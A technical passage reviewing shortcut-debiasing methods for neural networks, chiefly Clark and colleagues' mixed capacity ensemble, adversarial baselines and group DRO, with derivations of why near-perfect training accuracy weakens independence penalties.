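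The other experiment used beer reviews that rate appearance, aroma and palate. These ratings tend to rise and fall together, and the environments differed in how closely they did so. When the invariant method selected 20 words for appearance, 58% of them came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance, compared with 16% for the better of two earlier methods. With 10 words selected for aroma, the invariant method and the better earlier method were about equal, at 48% and 49%.

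The method requires an extra predictor, and it requires environment labels during training but not afterwards. It does not measure whether R contains B. A shortcut that is equally reliable in every training environment produces no gap between the two predictors' losses. There is also no gap when both predictors can fit every training example from the representation, because both losses are then close to zero.

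## Mixed capacity ensembles and the adversarial baseline, 2020

The methods so far need a record of B, labels for the environments, or a second network designed to capture only the shortcut. Clark and colleagues try to avoid all three with a mixed capacity ensemble, in which they train a small model and a large one together. They assume that shortcuts are usually simpler than the patterns that hold on new data, so the small model should learn the shortcut, and they use the large model alone at test time. The small model's features replace the bias variable, and the aim is to make the two models' features independent given the label.

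Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer acknowledge that their assumption that shortcuts are simple can fail. They expect complex shortcuts to do less harm, because models are less likely to learn them.

### Dividing the work between two models

Let R be the large model's features and S the small model's. Each model has a classifier that turns its features into class probabilities, q_R and q_S. The ensemble multiplies the two and divides by the frequency of the class, so that it does not count that frequency twice:

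q(y) ∝ q_R(y) · q_S(y) / P(y)

Training minimises

L(ensemble) + w · L(small model)

where L is cross-entropy and w is 0.2 in the main experiments. The term with w rewards the small model for predicting as much as it can by itself, which leaves the rest to the large model.

The two-colour digits show which ways of dividing the features between the classifiers give a lower loss. Suppose again that shape is misread 5% of the time and that colour disagrees with the class 10% of the time. The table gives the losses in bits if each classifier outputs the true class probabilities given its own features.

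| Small model's features | Large model's features | Ensemble loss | Small model's loss | Total at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Shape | 0.171 | 0.469 | 0.265 |
| Colour | Shape and colour | 0.295 | 0.469 | 0.389 |
| Nothing | Shape and colour | 0.171 | 1 | 0.371 |
| Shape | Colour | 0.171 | 0.286 | 0.228 |
| Shape and colour | Nothing | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.205 |

The top row shows the division that Clark and colleagues want. Its loss is lower than in the next two rows but no lower than in the last two, where the small model uses the shape. Minimizing the loss therefore gives the small model the most predictive evidence it can handle, and only its limited capacity stops it from using the shape. Consistent with this, when they used the same architecture for both models, accuracy was often worse than without any debiasing, and the "small" model was often at least as accurate as the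 other on ordinary data.

They also tried training the small model, freezing it, and then training the large model in an ensemble with it. This always worked badly, sometimes almost as badly as guessing, probably because the small model had learned much more than the shortcut. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) made the two-stage approach work for language inference by choosing a very weak small model with 4 million parameters. When the small model had 41 million parameters, the large model's accuracy on ordinary examples fell to 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

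### What the product form penalises

The ensemble's formula comes from Bayes' rule. If R and S are independent given Y, then

P(y|r,s) ∝ P(r,s|y) P(y) = P(r|y) P(s|y) P(y) ∝ P(y|r) P(y|s) / P(y)

The middle equality uses the independence. The last step applies Bayes' rule to each model separately and drops P(r) and P(s), which are the same for every class.

An ensemble restricted to this form is exact if the features are conditionally independent, but it counts evidence twice if both models use it. Suppose each model's only feature is the colour. Each classifier gives odds of 9 to 1 for the matching class, so the ensemble gives 81 to 1, or 98.8%, although the correct probability is still 90%. Its loss is 0.652 bits, compared with 0.469 for either model alone. The loss falls if one model stops using the colour.

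The chain rule for Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the exact size of the penalty:

extra loss = I(R;S|Y) − D

D is the divergence between the actual joint distribution of R and S and the one they would have if they were independent within each class. In the example, the extra loss is 0.469 − 0.286 = 0.183 bits.

The penalty is thus never larger than the conditional mutual information, and it can be zero even when the features are strongly dependent. If both models store the outcome of the same coin flip, unrelated to the class, I(R;S|Y) and D are both 1 bit and the penalty is zero. Clark and colleagues write that the product form is a good model only if the features are conditionally independent, but this condition is too strong. The product form discourages the two models from sharing evidence about the label, which may be enough for debiasing because a shortcut is evidence about the label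 in the training data.

### Why the method needs an argmin

If the two classifiers were trained on the ensemble's loss, they could avoid the penalty without giving up any information. Each could output odds of 3 to 1 for the colour, and the product would be the correct 9 to 1. Clark and colleagues therefore set each classifier's weights to the values that minimise its own loss. Each classifier must then output 9 to 1 if its features contain the colour, whatever the other model's features contain.

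With unlimited data and perfect training, the two-colour example would not need this constraint. The unconstrained loss is lowest when the small model outputs odds of 9 to 1 for the colour and the large model supplies the evidence from the shape. But the total loss rises by only 0.021 bits if the small model outputs 3 to 1 and the large model supplies the rest of the colour evidence. Under the constraint, keeping the colour in both models raises it by 0.124 bits, so the constraint can matter when training stops short of the optimum.

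The gradient must account for how the fitted classifiers change with the features. Each classifier minimises its own loss while the networks minimise a different one, so the problem is bilevel and the envelope theorem does not apply. Suppose again that both models' features contain only the colour. If the large model's classifier is held fixed, shrinking that model's colour feature appears to reduce the ensemble's overconfidence, at an initial rate of 0.28 bits per unit of scale. But the refitted classifier cancels the rescaling, as in the ridge regression without its penalty, so the true derivative is zero apart from the effect of the weight penalty. Without accounting for the refitting, training would therefore favour a rescaling that achieves nothing, rather than only changes in the information the features carry.

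### The algorithm

For every batch of training examples, the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the features of both models.
2. For each model separately, fit a linear classifier to the batch's labels by minimising its cross-entropy plus α times the L2 norm of its weights.
3. Combine the two classifiers' outputs into the ensemble's prediction and compute the total loss.
4. Send the gradient back to both networks, including the part that passes through the fitted weights, for which Gould and colleagues' formula gives a closed form.

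The features are the scores that a standard network computes just before it converts them to probabilities, one per class. The classifier adds a linear correction to these scores:

c(r) = r + Wr + b

If W and b are zero, the scores pass through unchanged and there is no penalty. With ten digits, W and b contain 110 numbers, so fitting them is a small logistic regression that standard solvers finish quickly, especially when they start from the previous batch's solution.

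Without the penalty, a slight change in the features could make the best weights jump. Clark and colleagues suggest lowering α until learning is no longer smooth, but a range of values worked and they used 0.002 throughout. Batches have at least 256 examples and contain enough of each class for the fitted probabilities to be reasonable estimates. Fitting a classifier requires labels, which are not available at test time, so at that stage they use weights fitted in advance to a large sample of the training data. Solving for the weights roughly doubled the training time of an image network and added about 30% to that of larger language models.

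### The adversarial baseline

For comparison, Clark and colleagues replace the argmin with the equalized-odds adversary of Zhang and colleagues and keep the rest of the ensemble. They use two linear adversaries. One predicts the small model's output from the large model's log-probabilities and the true label, and the other predicts the large model's output from the small model's log-probabilities and the true label. The adversaries train alongside the two models, which are trained to increase the adversaries' losses.

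Each adversarial loss depends on both models, because one supplies the input and the other supplies the target. Clark and colleagues stop the gradient to the model that supplies the target, since training could otherwise diverge. AllenNLP's documentation for its *adversarial bias mitigator*, an implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method, warns of the same problem and recommends small steps for both the predictor and the adversary.

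No single setting of the adversary worked on every dataset, so Clark and colleagues chose w and the adversarial loss weight separately for each dataset, using a development set with the same distribution as the OOD test set. The chosen loss weights range from 0.005 to 0.16. For their own method they used w = 0.2 on every dataset, but they also needed OOD development data to find that value.

These adversaries are weak, partly because they are linear. The label can shift an adversary's prediction but cannot change how that prediction depends on the other model's output. Suppose the two outputs always agree within one class and always disagree within the other, and the classes are equally common. Each output then determines the other once the label is known, but the best linear adversary ignores its input and does no better than chance. The adversaries also receive only the models' outputs.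 There is just one adversary for each direction of prediction, whereas Elazar and Goldberg had found that several adversaries worked better.

### Digits with three kinds of shortcut

Two other comparisons isolate parts of the method. One drops the independence constraint and trains the ensemble normally. The other fits the classifiers separately but treats their weights as constants when computing the gradient. A "known bias" version, which serves as an approximate upper bound, trains the large model alongside one that Clark and colleagues built to use only the shortcut.

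The experiments test three kinds of shortcut added to MNIST images, each matching the label 90% of the time. In the background version, colour fills the whole background. In the patch version, it fills one square of a 5×5 grid whose other squares have random colours. In the split version, the label depends on a pair of colours in separate vertical stripes. The table gives the average accuracy over 100 runs, in per cent. OOD images are modified at random, and ordinary images are modified as in training.

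| Method | Background, OOD | Background, ordinary | Patch, OOD | Patch, ordinary | Split, OOD | Split, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.21 | 93.92 | 74.34 | 86.70 | 92.36 | 93.69 |
| No independence constraint | 78.75 | 94.95 | 69.40 | 85.53 | 91.29 | 93.94 |
| No gradient through the argmin | 78.39 | 94.34 | 71.93 | 86.67 | 92.35 | 93.78 |
| Adversary | 80.57 | 93.37 | 70.31 | 82.78 | 91.24 | 93.43 |
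| No debiasing | 67.76 | 95.46 | 58.53 | 90.34 | 88.77 | 94.72 |
| Known bias | 84.59 | 91.17 | 72.96 | 79.72 | 91.27 | 91.61 |

Most of the improvement comes from training two models together. On coloured backgrounds, the ensemble without the constraint provides 11.0 of the 13.5 points gained, and the constraint adds the remaining 2.5. It adds 4.9 points on patches and 1.1 on stripes.

The gradient through the argmin accounts for all of the constraint's benefit on backgrounds, about half on patches, and none on stripes. The full method beats the known-bias version on patches and stripes, so that version is not an upper bound.

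The adversary comes within 0.6 points on backgrounds and trails by 4.0 on patches, but only the adversary was tuned separately for each dataset. When Clark and colleagues also tuned w for their own argmin method, its scores on the digits rose to 82.14%, 75.22% and 93.06%, between 1.6 and 4.9 points ahead of the tuned adversary.

### Questions about images

Apart from the artificial digits, the largest gain was on VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images with reversed answer patterns. Grand and Belinkov had also used this dataset. The large model was LXMERT, a network pre-trained on images and their captions. The small model reused LXMERT's intermediate features for the question and the image.

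Each batch is too small to include every possible answer, so Clark and colleagues gave each of the ten most common answers its own set of classifier settings and made all the others share one set. The classifier could only rescale and shift a score. They therefore enforced only a rough version of independence given the label here.

They also added answer pruning. A simple rule such as "a question beginning 'How many' needs a number" is useful on new data too, but the small model may learn it, along with the shortcut, instead of the large model. At test time they therefore ruled out every answer to which the small model gave an extremely low probability, and used the large model to choose among the rest. They set the threshold so that pruning would remove the correct answer less than 0.1% of the time on ordinary data.

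| Method | OOD accuracy | OOD, without pruning | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary, without pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 68.44 | 66.10 | 74.03 | 72.72 |
| No independence constraint | 59.10 | 37.32 | 67.56 | 49.28 |
| No gradient through the argmin | 61.64 | 47.55 | 67.99 | 55.54 |
| Adversary | 66.08 | 26.16 | 72.17 | 37.47 |
| No debiasing | 57.65 | – | 76.95 | – |
| Known bias | 70.32 | – | 70.78 | – |

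With pruning, the adversary is only 2.4 points behind the full method. Without pruning, the gap is 40 points, and the adversary's large model is much worse than a model without any debiasing, even on ordinary questions. The large model evidently lost basic information about which answers suit which questions and depends on the small model for it. The full method's large model works almost as well alone. Tuning may partly explain the result, though. Clark and colleagues do not say whether they chose the adversary's settings by its accuracy with pruning, and other settings might have produced a better large model.

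The comparison with the version without the constraint depends on how w is tuned. For the full method, w = 0.2 was also the best value on this dataset. Without the constraint, w = 0.1 was better, raising accuracy from 59.1% to 65.4% with pruning and from 37.3% to 55.8% without pruning. This shrinks the benefit of the constraint from 9.3 to 3.0 percentage points with pruning, and from 28.8 to 10.3 without. The benefit is still substantial, but the main comparison overstates it by a factor of about three.

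Tuning on VQA-CP can also be especially misleading. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) point out that the benchmark's reversed answer patterns let a model score well by avoiding the usual answer to each type of question. In their experiments, drawing answers at random could beat the best published methods on some types of question. They criticise researchers for choosing settings on the test set and for measuring ordinary accuracy only after retraining on a more balanced dataset.

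Clark and colleagues set aside 40,000 of the 200,000 test questions for tuning. They also measured ordinary accuracy, without retraining, on questions held out from the training set. A model that only avoided the usual answers would do badly on those held-out questions, but their model answered 74.0% correctly. The tuning questions have the same reversed pattern as the test questions, so the settings suit this test better than they would suit an unknown shift.

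### Language inference

For language inference, they fine-tuned BERT on the MNLI dataset. The small model compared the words of the two sentences, making little use of word order. They used two out-of-distribution tests. MNLI Hard contains only examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. HANS contains 30,000 pairs of sentences that share most of their words, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will often be wrong. They did no tuning on HANS.

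| Method | MNLI Hard | HANS | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.58 | 64.43 | 83.28 |
| No independence constraint | 77.24 | 64.25 | 83.38 |
| No gradient through the argmin | 76.44 | 62.18 | 83.88 |
| Adversary | 77.10 | 63.03 | 83.35 |
| No debiasing | 75.62 | 61.04 | 84.28 |
| Known bias (hypothesis only) | 79.78 | 62.23 | 76.90 |

The constraint adds 0.3 points on MNLI Hard and 0.2 on HANS, which is too little to count as evidence for it. These are averages of ten runs, and Clark and colleagues do not report the spread across runs. HANS scores vary a lot between runs that differ only in random seed. *Guide the Learner* (2023) reports standard deviations of up to 2.8 points for related methods, and *UNMASK* (2026) found 1.7 points for ordinary BERT and 4.1 for a debiased ensemble. If the standard deviation here was between 2 and 4 points, the difference between two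 ten-run averages has a standard error of 0.9 to 1.8. The full method's lead of 1.4 points over the adversary could then also be due to chance. Its lead of 3.4 over ordinary training is more likely to be real.

Fitting the classifiers separately without the full gradient did worse here than using no constraint, on both tests. One would expect this if the incomplete gradient rewards rescaling that the next fit undoes, although the differences are again small.

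### Later comparisons

No one seems to have independently replicated the full method. The published code, *Debiasing with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, omits the experiment on questions about images, where the constraint helped most. If large batches need too much memory, its instructions suggest either using the adversary or dropping the constraint, and describe both options as "still pretty effective".

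Simpler methods have since scored higher on HANS. Sanh and colleagues' two-stage ensemble, which has no independence constraint, raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.8%. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, reached 71.2% by training a small model jointly with BERT. The small model takes its input from BERT's third layer. When it assigns the correct answer a probability above 80%, they give the example less weight in training the main model. They also add noise to the features the small model relies on most. Clark and colleagues had tried using BERT's third and sixth layers as their small model without success, perhaps because even these layers can represent much more than shortcuts.

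Ghaddar and colleagues follow Clark and colleagues in using out-of-distribution data to choose one setting for all tasks, but their results table omits the mixed capacity ensemble, so it doesn't provide a controlled comparison with that method. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) also leaves the ensemble out of its examples of restricting the small model's capacity, naming only Sanh's and Ghaddar's methods.

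Comparing scores across papers is no more reliable on VQA-CP. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) reports 47.2% for LXMERT without debiasing, 10 points below Clark and colleagues' figure for the same network. Newer debiasing methods built on LXMERT reach about 71%, according to *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* (2026), but a difference of less than 3 points means little when the baselines differ so much.

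Success on VQA-CP may not carry over to other shortcuts, either. The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) lists results on VQA-CE, a test of shortcuts that can involve the image as well as the question. Only one of seven debiasing methods did better than the ordinary baseline model, by 0.05 points. The mixed capacity ensemble was not one of the seven, so these results don't test the claim that it handles unknown shortcuts.

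Nobody has measured whether the method makes the features conditionally independent. Clark and colleagues report accuracy but no estimate of I(R;S|Y), and they did not train a fresh attacker on the large model's features. Their results therefore do not show that the argmin enforces independence better than the adversary does. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) gives a reason not to infer independence from accuracy. In its MNLI experiments, every debiasing method improved accuracy on the HANS examples that contradict the shortcut, yet probes extracted the shortcut more easily from the debiased representations than from the ordinary one.

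### ImageNet Animals

The last experiment used photographs of fish, insects, dogs, birds, hoofed animals and snakes, with 10,000 training images of each. The shortcut was the background, such as open sky behind birds or twigs around insects. To find images with misleading backgrounds, Clark and colleagues trained a classifier on 9×9-pixel patches and selected the images in which it classified few patches correctly. The large model was ResNet-18, a standard image network, and the small model branched off after its first block of layers.

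| Method | Under 5% of patches correct | Under 10% | Under 20% | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.01 | 81.72 | 83.84 | 90.05 |
| No independence constraint | 80.97 | 82.29 | 84.25 | 89.83 |
| Adversary | 79.16 | 81.05 | 83.42 | 89.91 |
| No debiasing | 78.42 | 80.53 | 83.22 | 90.70 |
| Known bias | 87.71 | 87.54 | 86.93 | 78.38 |

Here the constraint reduced accuracy on all three sets of misleading images, by 1.0 point on the hardest. Without the constraint, the ensemble gained 2.6 points over ordinary training, far less than the 9.3 points the known-bias version gained. Training without the gradient through the argmin did not converge, so there are no results for it.

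Tuning w reduces the accuracy lost to the constraint on the hardest images to about half a point (80.47% against 81.02%). The lead over the adversary is uncertain, because the tuned adversary scores 79.16% on these images in the main results but 80.33% in the appendix, and both figures are supposed to come from its best setting. With the higher figure, the two methods are practically equal.

Clark and colleagues suggest that the constraint failed because the model reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training images. This made the argmin degenerate, because a classifier that already fits the labels has almost no errors left to correct. They did not test this explanation, for example by stopping training earlier or raising α. Another possible explanation is that shape and background are dependent even among birds, as they would be if birds with spread wings appear against the sky more often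 than perched ones do. A constraint that treats them as independent would then reduce accuracy however well the model fit its training images.

The digit experiments also complicate the explanation. Those networks trained on at most 2,000 images until their loss stopped falling, so they may have fitted almost all of them too, yet the constraint helped. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, may have kept the fit from becoming perfect, but Clark and colleagues do not report training accuracy for the digits.

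## How near-perfect training accuracy removes the training signal

Clark and colleagues attribute the ImageNet Animals result to near-perfect training accuracy, which they say makes the argmin degenerate, but they did not derive this explanation. The mathematics supports it, and most of the other objectives have a similar weakness. The derivations here rest on textbook facts about entropy and logistic regression. The worked numbers for the digits and for single features are illustrative calculations, not measurements from the papers.

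A model interpolates when it classifies every training example correctly. Suppose two networks interpolate the two-colour digits, one by using shape and the other by using colour and memorising the 10% of training images whose colour is misleading. Both predict the same labels on the training set, so any penalty computed only from the predicted and true training labels has the same value for both. But on new images with random colours, the shape network is always right and the colour network is right half the time.

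### Adversaries that receive only the output

Write Ŷ for the network's answer. If Ŷ = Y on every training example, then Ŷ adds nothing to what Y already reveals about the colour:

I(Ŷ;B|Y) = H(B|Y) − H(B|Ŷ,Y) = H(B|Y) − H(B|Y) = 0

The best adversary that receives the answer and the label therefore has a loss of H(B|Y), or 0.469 bits, against either network. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a loss implies Ŷ ⊥ B | Y, but here the independence holds only for the training examples. On new images with the usual colours, the colour network's answer is the colour, so I(Ŷ;B|Y) is at its maximum of 0.469 bits.

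Most adversaries receive probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, which delays the problem. A network can classify every example correctly and still be 99% confident when the colour matches and 95% confident when it does not. An adversary can then predict the colour from the confidence. The training signal shrinks as training pushes both figures towards 100%, because the gradient through a probability p contains the factor p(1−p), which is 0.0475 at 95% and 0.001 at 99.9%.

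Clark and colleagues' adversaries receive log-probabilities, which do not flatten out in this way, but each has to predict the other model's output. When the large model interpolates the training data, the label alone predicts its output, so the adversary predicting that output gains nothing from the small model's log-probabilities. The adversary predicting the small model's output still provides a training signal as long as the small model makes mistakes.

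Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, observed the effect with MinDiff, a method in TensorFlow's Responsible AI toolkit. MinDiff penalises a kernel distance between the network's outputs for two groups, among examples with the positive label, and has no adversary. The networks had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as B. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and the networks missed blond men far more often than blond women. The table shows the gap between these error rates on test images, in percentage points, for networks of different widths. Networks wider than about 11 could fit the whole training set.

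| Width | Fits the training set | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 9 | No | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 19 | Yes | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 | 41.6 |

Only the narrowest network clearly benefited from the penalty. The effect at width 9 is no larger than at width 19, so it seems to fade gradually rather than switch off where networks begin to interpolate. The training curves are more direct evidence. In a network that could interpolate, the classification loss and the gap on the training images both reached zero after about 20,000 of 48,000 steps. This left the penalty nothing to reduce, although the gap on test images was still over 40 points.

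Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) had found something similar with chest X-rays in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a scan with the disease scores higher than one without it. They trained a network with an equalized-odds penalty to detect consolidation, a sign of fluid in the lungs, and its training AUC was 0.998 for both men and women. On the test set, its AUC differed by 0.116 between men and women, compared with 0.088 for a network trained without the penalty.

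Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that such penalties can make a model less fair, but the test set has only 234 images. On about 45,000 validation images, the gap was 0.004 with the penalty and 0.006 without it. The penalty seems to have had very little effect, as one would expect if there was almost nothing in the training data for it to correct.

Veldanda and colleagues note that demographic parity is an exception. Here the adversary does not see the label, so the penalty is on I(Ŷ;B), the mutual information between the prediction and B. When every training prediction is correct, this equals I(Y;B), which is 0.531 bits. The penalty therefore remains, but the network can lower it only by misclassifying training examples.

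### Adversaries that receive the representation

A penalty on the representation R can stay above zero even at perfect training accuracy. For example, R = (Y,B) allows perfect classification but still reveals 0.469 bits about the colour given the label. An adversary that receives R and Y can detect this dependence, and so can kernel penalties on R, such as CIRCE.

Interpolation could still remove the signal if it changed R itself. When a network trains well past zero training error, the last-layer features of each class tend to contract towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. If they contracted completely, R would be a function of Y on the training set, so I(R;B|Y) would be zero there, even for the colour network.

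Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, show that the collapse can be far from complete. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a network on the five merged labels. By the usual measures, the features collapsed into five clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. They found these smaller clusters with an unsupervised method and trained a linear classifier on the resulting clusters. The classifier identified the ten original classes in new images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

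The original class serves as B in this experiment because the features reveal information about it beyond the training label. The clusters persisted after 1,000 passes through the data, but they did not appear in every architecture, and similar subclasses, such as bicycles and motorcycles, stayed mixed together. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a particular shortcut survives.

A feature can also survive at a very small scale. Let the label Y and the colour B be ±1, and let R = Y + 0.01B. The variance of R within each class is then less than a ten-thousandth of the variance between classes, but R still determines the colour exactly. An adversary needs large weights to detect it, and a fixed-width kernel, as in HSIC, is barely sensitive to it.

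Memorisation by the adversary causes the opposite error, an overestimate of the leak. Almost every training image has a slightly different R, so a large adversary can memorise the colour for each R. Its training loss then falls to zero, which suggests a leak of 0.469 bits even if R contains only the class and noise unrelated to colour. Training against this adversary blurs the differences between individual images and does not necessarily remove any shortcut.

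The training features also may not resemble those of new images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that collapse occurs reliably on training data but not on test data. Galanti, György and Hutter reported in 2021 that it does carry over to new samples, so the evidence is mixed. Where it does not carry over, an adversary fitted to the training features can miss information that the features of new images contain.

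In Cherepanova and colleagues' work on face recognition, a penalty on features did keep changing the network. Without the penalty, an adversary predicted gender from test photographs with 97.4% accuracy. With a strong penalty, its accuracy was 44% or 56%, depending on whether the penalty applied to images of women or of men. They conclude that the features no longer depend on gender, but an adversary that gives the same answer for every image gets these same scores, and its failure to predict gender does not prove that the features are independent of gender.

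Even a penalty that stays active may not be enough. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that in some settings no learning method that interpolates can avoid the spurious feature.

### Gaps between losses

The loss gap that Chang and colleagues penalise has an upper limit when both predictors are the best possible:

I(Y;E|R) = H(Y|R) − H(Y|R,E) ≤ H(Y|R)

The inequality holds because entropy cannot be negative. If R identifies the class of every training example, H(Y|R) is zero on the training set, so the gap is zero too. Replacing E with B gives the same bound for sufficiency, I(Y;B|R).

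A similar bound holds for imperfect predictors. Cross-entropy losses cannot be negative either, so the measured gap L_i − L_e is at most L_i, and the objective L_i + λ(L_i − L_e) is at most (1 + λ)L_i. A large λ cannot keep the penalty effective, because the whole objective still goes to zero as the classification loss L_i does.

On the coloured digits with 25% label noise, a network that uses only shape has a loss of 0.811 bits and no gap, while one that uses colour and memorises every exception has zero loss and no gap. The second network therefore has a lower objective value for every λ. Chang and colleagues' limit on the number of selected words makes memorisation harder, but ten consecutive words are often unique to one review.

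IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimisation, penalises the squared slope of the loss when all the network's scores are multiplied by a common factor. If each training example has a score of m in favour of its correct class, measured in natural-log odds, this slope is

−m / (1 + exp(m))

The squared slope is 0.057 at m = 2, where the network is 88% confident, and about 0.0000002 at m = 10. Almost any classifier therefore passes when all its answers are right and very confident.

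### Argmin classifiers on separable data

In a mixed capacity ensemble, the algorithm fits a logistic regression to each model's scores in every batch. If the scores classify the whole batch correctly, the batch is linearly separable, and logistic regression has no best weights.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give a short proof for two classes. Multiply each example's features by its label, +1 or −1, and call the result xₙ. Separability means that some vector u satisfies u·xₙ > 0 for every n. If ℓ is the logistic loss, the slope of the total loss in the direction u, at any finite weights w, is

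Σ ℓ′(w·xₙ)(u·xₙ)

The derivative ℓ′ is always negative and u·xₙ is always positive, so the sum is negative. The loss can therefore always decrease, and it approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

Soudry and colleagues also prove that under gradient descent the direction of the weights converges to the separator with the widest margin, while their length grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The weights are roughly twice as long after a million steps as after a thousand. A classifier's predicted class depends only on the direction, but its confidence also depends on the length, so the length affects the result when an ensemble multiplies its classifiers' probabilities.

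Clark and colleagues' L2 term ensures that a minimiser exists, but it also determines what the minimiser is. Take two classes and a single score, which favours the correct class by s on every training example. The classifier multiplies the score by 1 + w, so that, as in their design, it can pass the score through unchanged without a penalty. With ½αw² as the penalty, the inner loss in natural-log units is

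f(s,w) = ln(1 + exp(−(1+w)s)) + ½αw²

Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Setting the derivative in w to zero gives

s(1−p) = αw

Only s and α appear in this equation. Because the data has no exceptions, the scale of the score and the strength of the penalty determine how confident the classifier should be. If there were exceptions, their share would determine it instead.

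The formula for implicit gradients that Gould and colleagues collected divides a mixed derivative by the curvature in w:

dw/ds = [(1−p) − (1+w)s·p(1−p)] / [s²p(1−p) + α]

The curvature in the denominator has two parts, s²p(1−p) from the logistic loss and α from the penalty. As p approaches 1, the numerator and the logistic part both approach zero but α stays fixed, so the ratio approaches zero. The table shows this for α = 0.002, the value Clark and colleagues used. The last column gives the derivative that would exactly cancel a rescaling of the score, as an unpenalised classifier does on non-separable data.

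| Score s | Fitted w | Curvature from the loss | dw/ds | dw/ds that cancels rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.86 | 0.0077 | −3.05 | −4.86 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.0065 | −0.222 | −0.330 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.0018 | −0.047 | −0.109 |
| 15 | 0.0022 | 0.00007 | −0.0020 | −0.067 |

Refitting undoes 63% of a small rescaling at s = 1 but only 3% at s = 15, where the classifier passes the network's score through almost unchanged. The constraint was supposed to stop the networks from setting their own confidence, but at s = 15 they can set it freely, and the method behaves like an ensemble without the constraint.

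Numerical error adds to the problem. At s = 15 and w = 0, the slope of the inner loss is about −0.000005, so a solver that stops when the magnitude of the slope is below 0.00001 would not adjust w at all. Reducing α does not help much, because the denominator then comes close to zero and the division magnifies small errors in the numerator.

### Double counting without exceptions

In the earlier example, two calibrated classifiers that both rely on colour, each 90% confident, give 98.8% confidence when combined. This raises the average loss by 0.183 bits (0.127 nats), which discourages the two models from sharing evidence. Images where colour is misleading add 0.304 bits to the average, and the remaining images reduce it by 0.121 bits. If colour matched the class 99.9% of the time and both classifiers were 99.9% confident, the loss would rise by only 0.0085 bits (0.006 nats).

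If each model's features identify the class of every training example, two calibrated classifiers are both certain and correct, and so is their product. The extra loss, I(R;S|Y) − D, is then zero however much information the models share, because its two terms are equal.

In practice the L2 term keeps the fitted classifiers short of certainty, which reverses the incentive. Suppose each classifier is right on every training example but only 90% sure. Each has a loss of 0.152 bits on its own. Combining them raises the confidence to 98.8% and lowers the loss to 0.018 bits. Double counting now lowers the training loss because the overconfident predictions are never wrong. At this level of confidence, sharing evidence lowers the loss whenever fewer than 4.2% of the training examples contradict that evidence.

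The reversed incentive is weak if the classifiers are already very confident. With s = 1 in the table above, each classifier assigns 99.2% probability to its prediction, and combining two of them lowers the loss by only 0.011 bits. By comparison, the same objective would have penalized sharing by 0.183 bits on data with 10% exceptions.

### Penalties at zero training error

The values in bits are for the two-colour digits.

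| Objective | What it penalises | Value on the training set at zero error |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary with the output only | I(Ŷ;B) | 0.531 bits, which only training mistakes can lower |
| Adversary with the output and label | I(Ŷ;B\|Y) | 0 for answers; approaches 0 for probabilities as they reach certainty |
| Adversary with R and the label | I(R;B\|Y) | Between 0 and 0.469 bits, depending on R |
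| Gap between two predictors' losses | I(Y;E\|R) | 0 |
| IRMv1 | Squared slope of the loss when scores are rescaled | Approaches 0 as confidence grows |
| Ensemble with argmin classifiers, no L2 term | Evidence that both models use | Undefined, because the classifiers have no finite minimiser |
| Ensemble with argmin classifiers and an L2 term | Evidence that both models use | Slightly negative, so sharing evidence lowers the loss |

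## Interpolating models and invariance, 2020 to 2023

Once a training objective reaches its minimum, it stops changing the network. Experiments with worst-group training, fairness penalties and invariant risk minimisation all encountered this limit. Wald and colleagues then proved that in some linear problems no objective can overcome it if the classifier fits its training data with a given margin.

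### Training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to study group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). This method sorts the training examples into groups by label and bias variable, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ, max over g: L_g(θ)

This objective has the same weakness, even though it has no independence penalty. Once a network fits every training example, every group's loss, including the largest, is close to zero.

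Besides Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used photographs of celebrities (hair colour as the label, gender as B) and MNLI (negation words as B). With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group. They then prevented this near-perfect fit, either by stopping training early or by raising the L2 penalty on the weights (weight decay) to 1,000 or 10,000 times its usual strength. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

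| Dataset | Training | Standard settings | Strong weight decay | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| Celebrities | Ordinary | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| Celebrities | Group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MNLI | Ordinary | 65.7% | – | 66.0% |
| MNLI | Group DRO | 66.4% | – | 77.7% |

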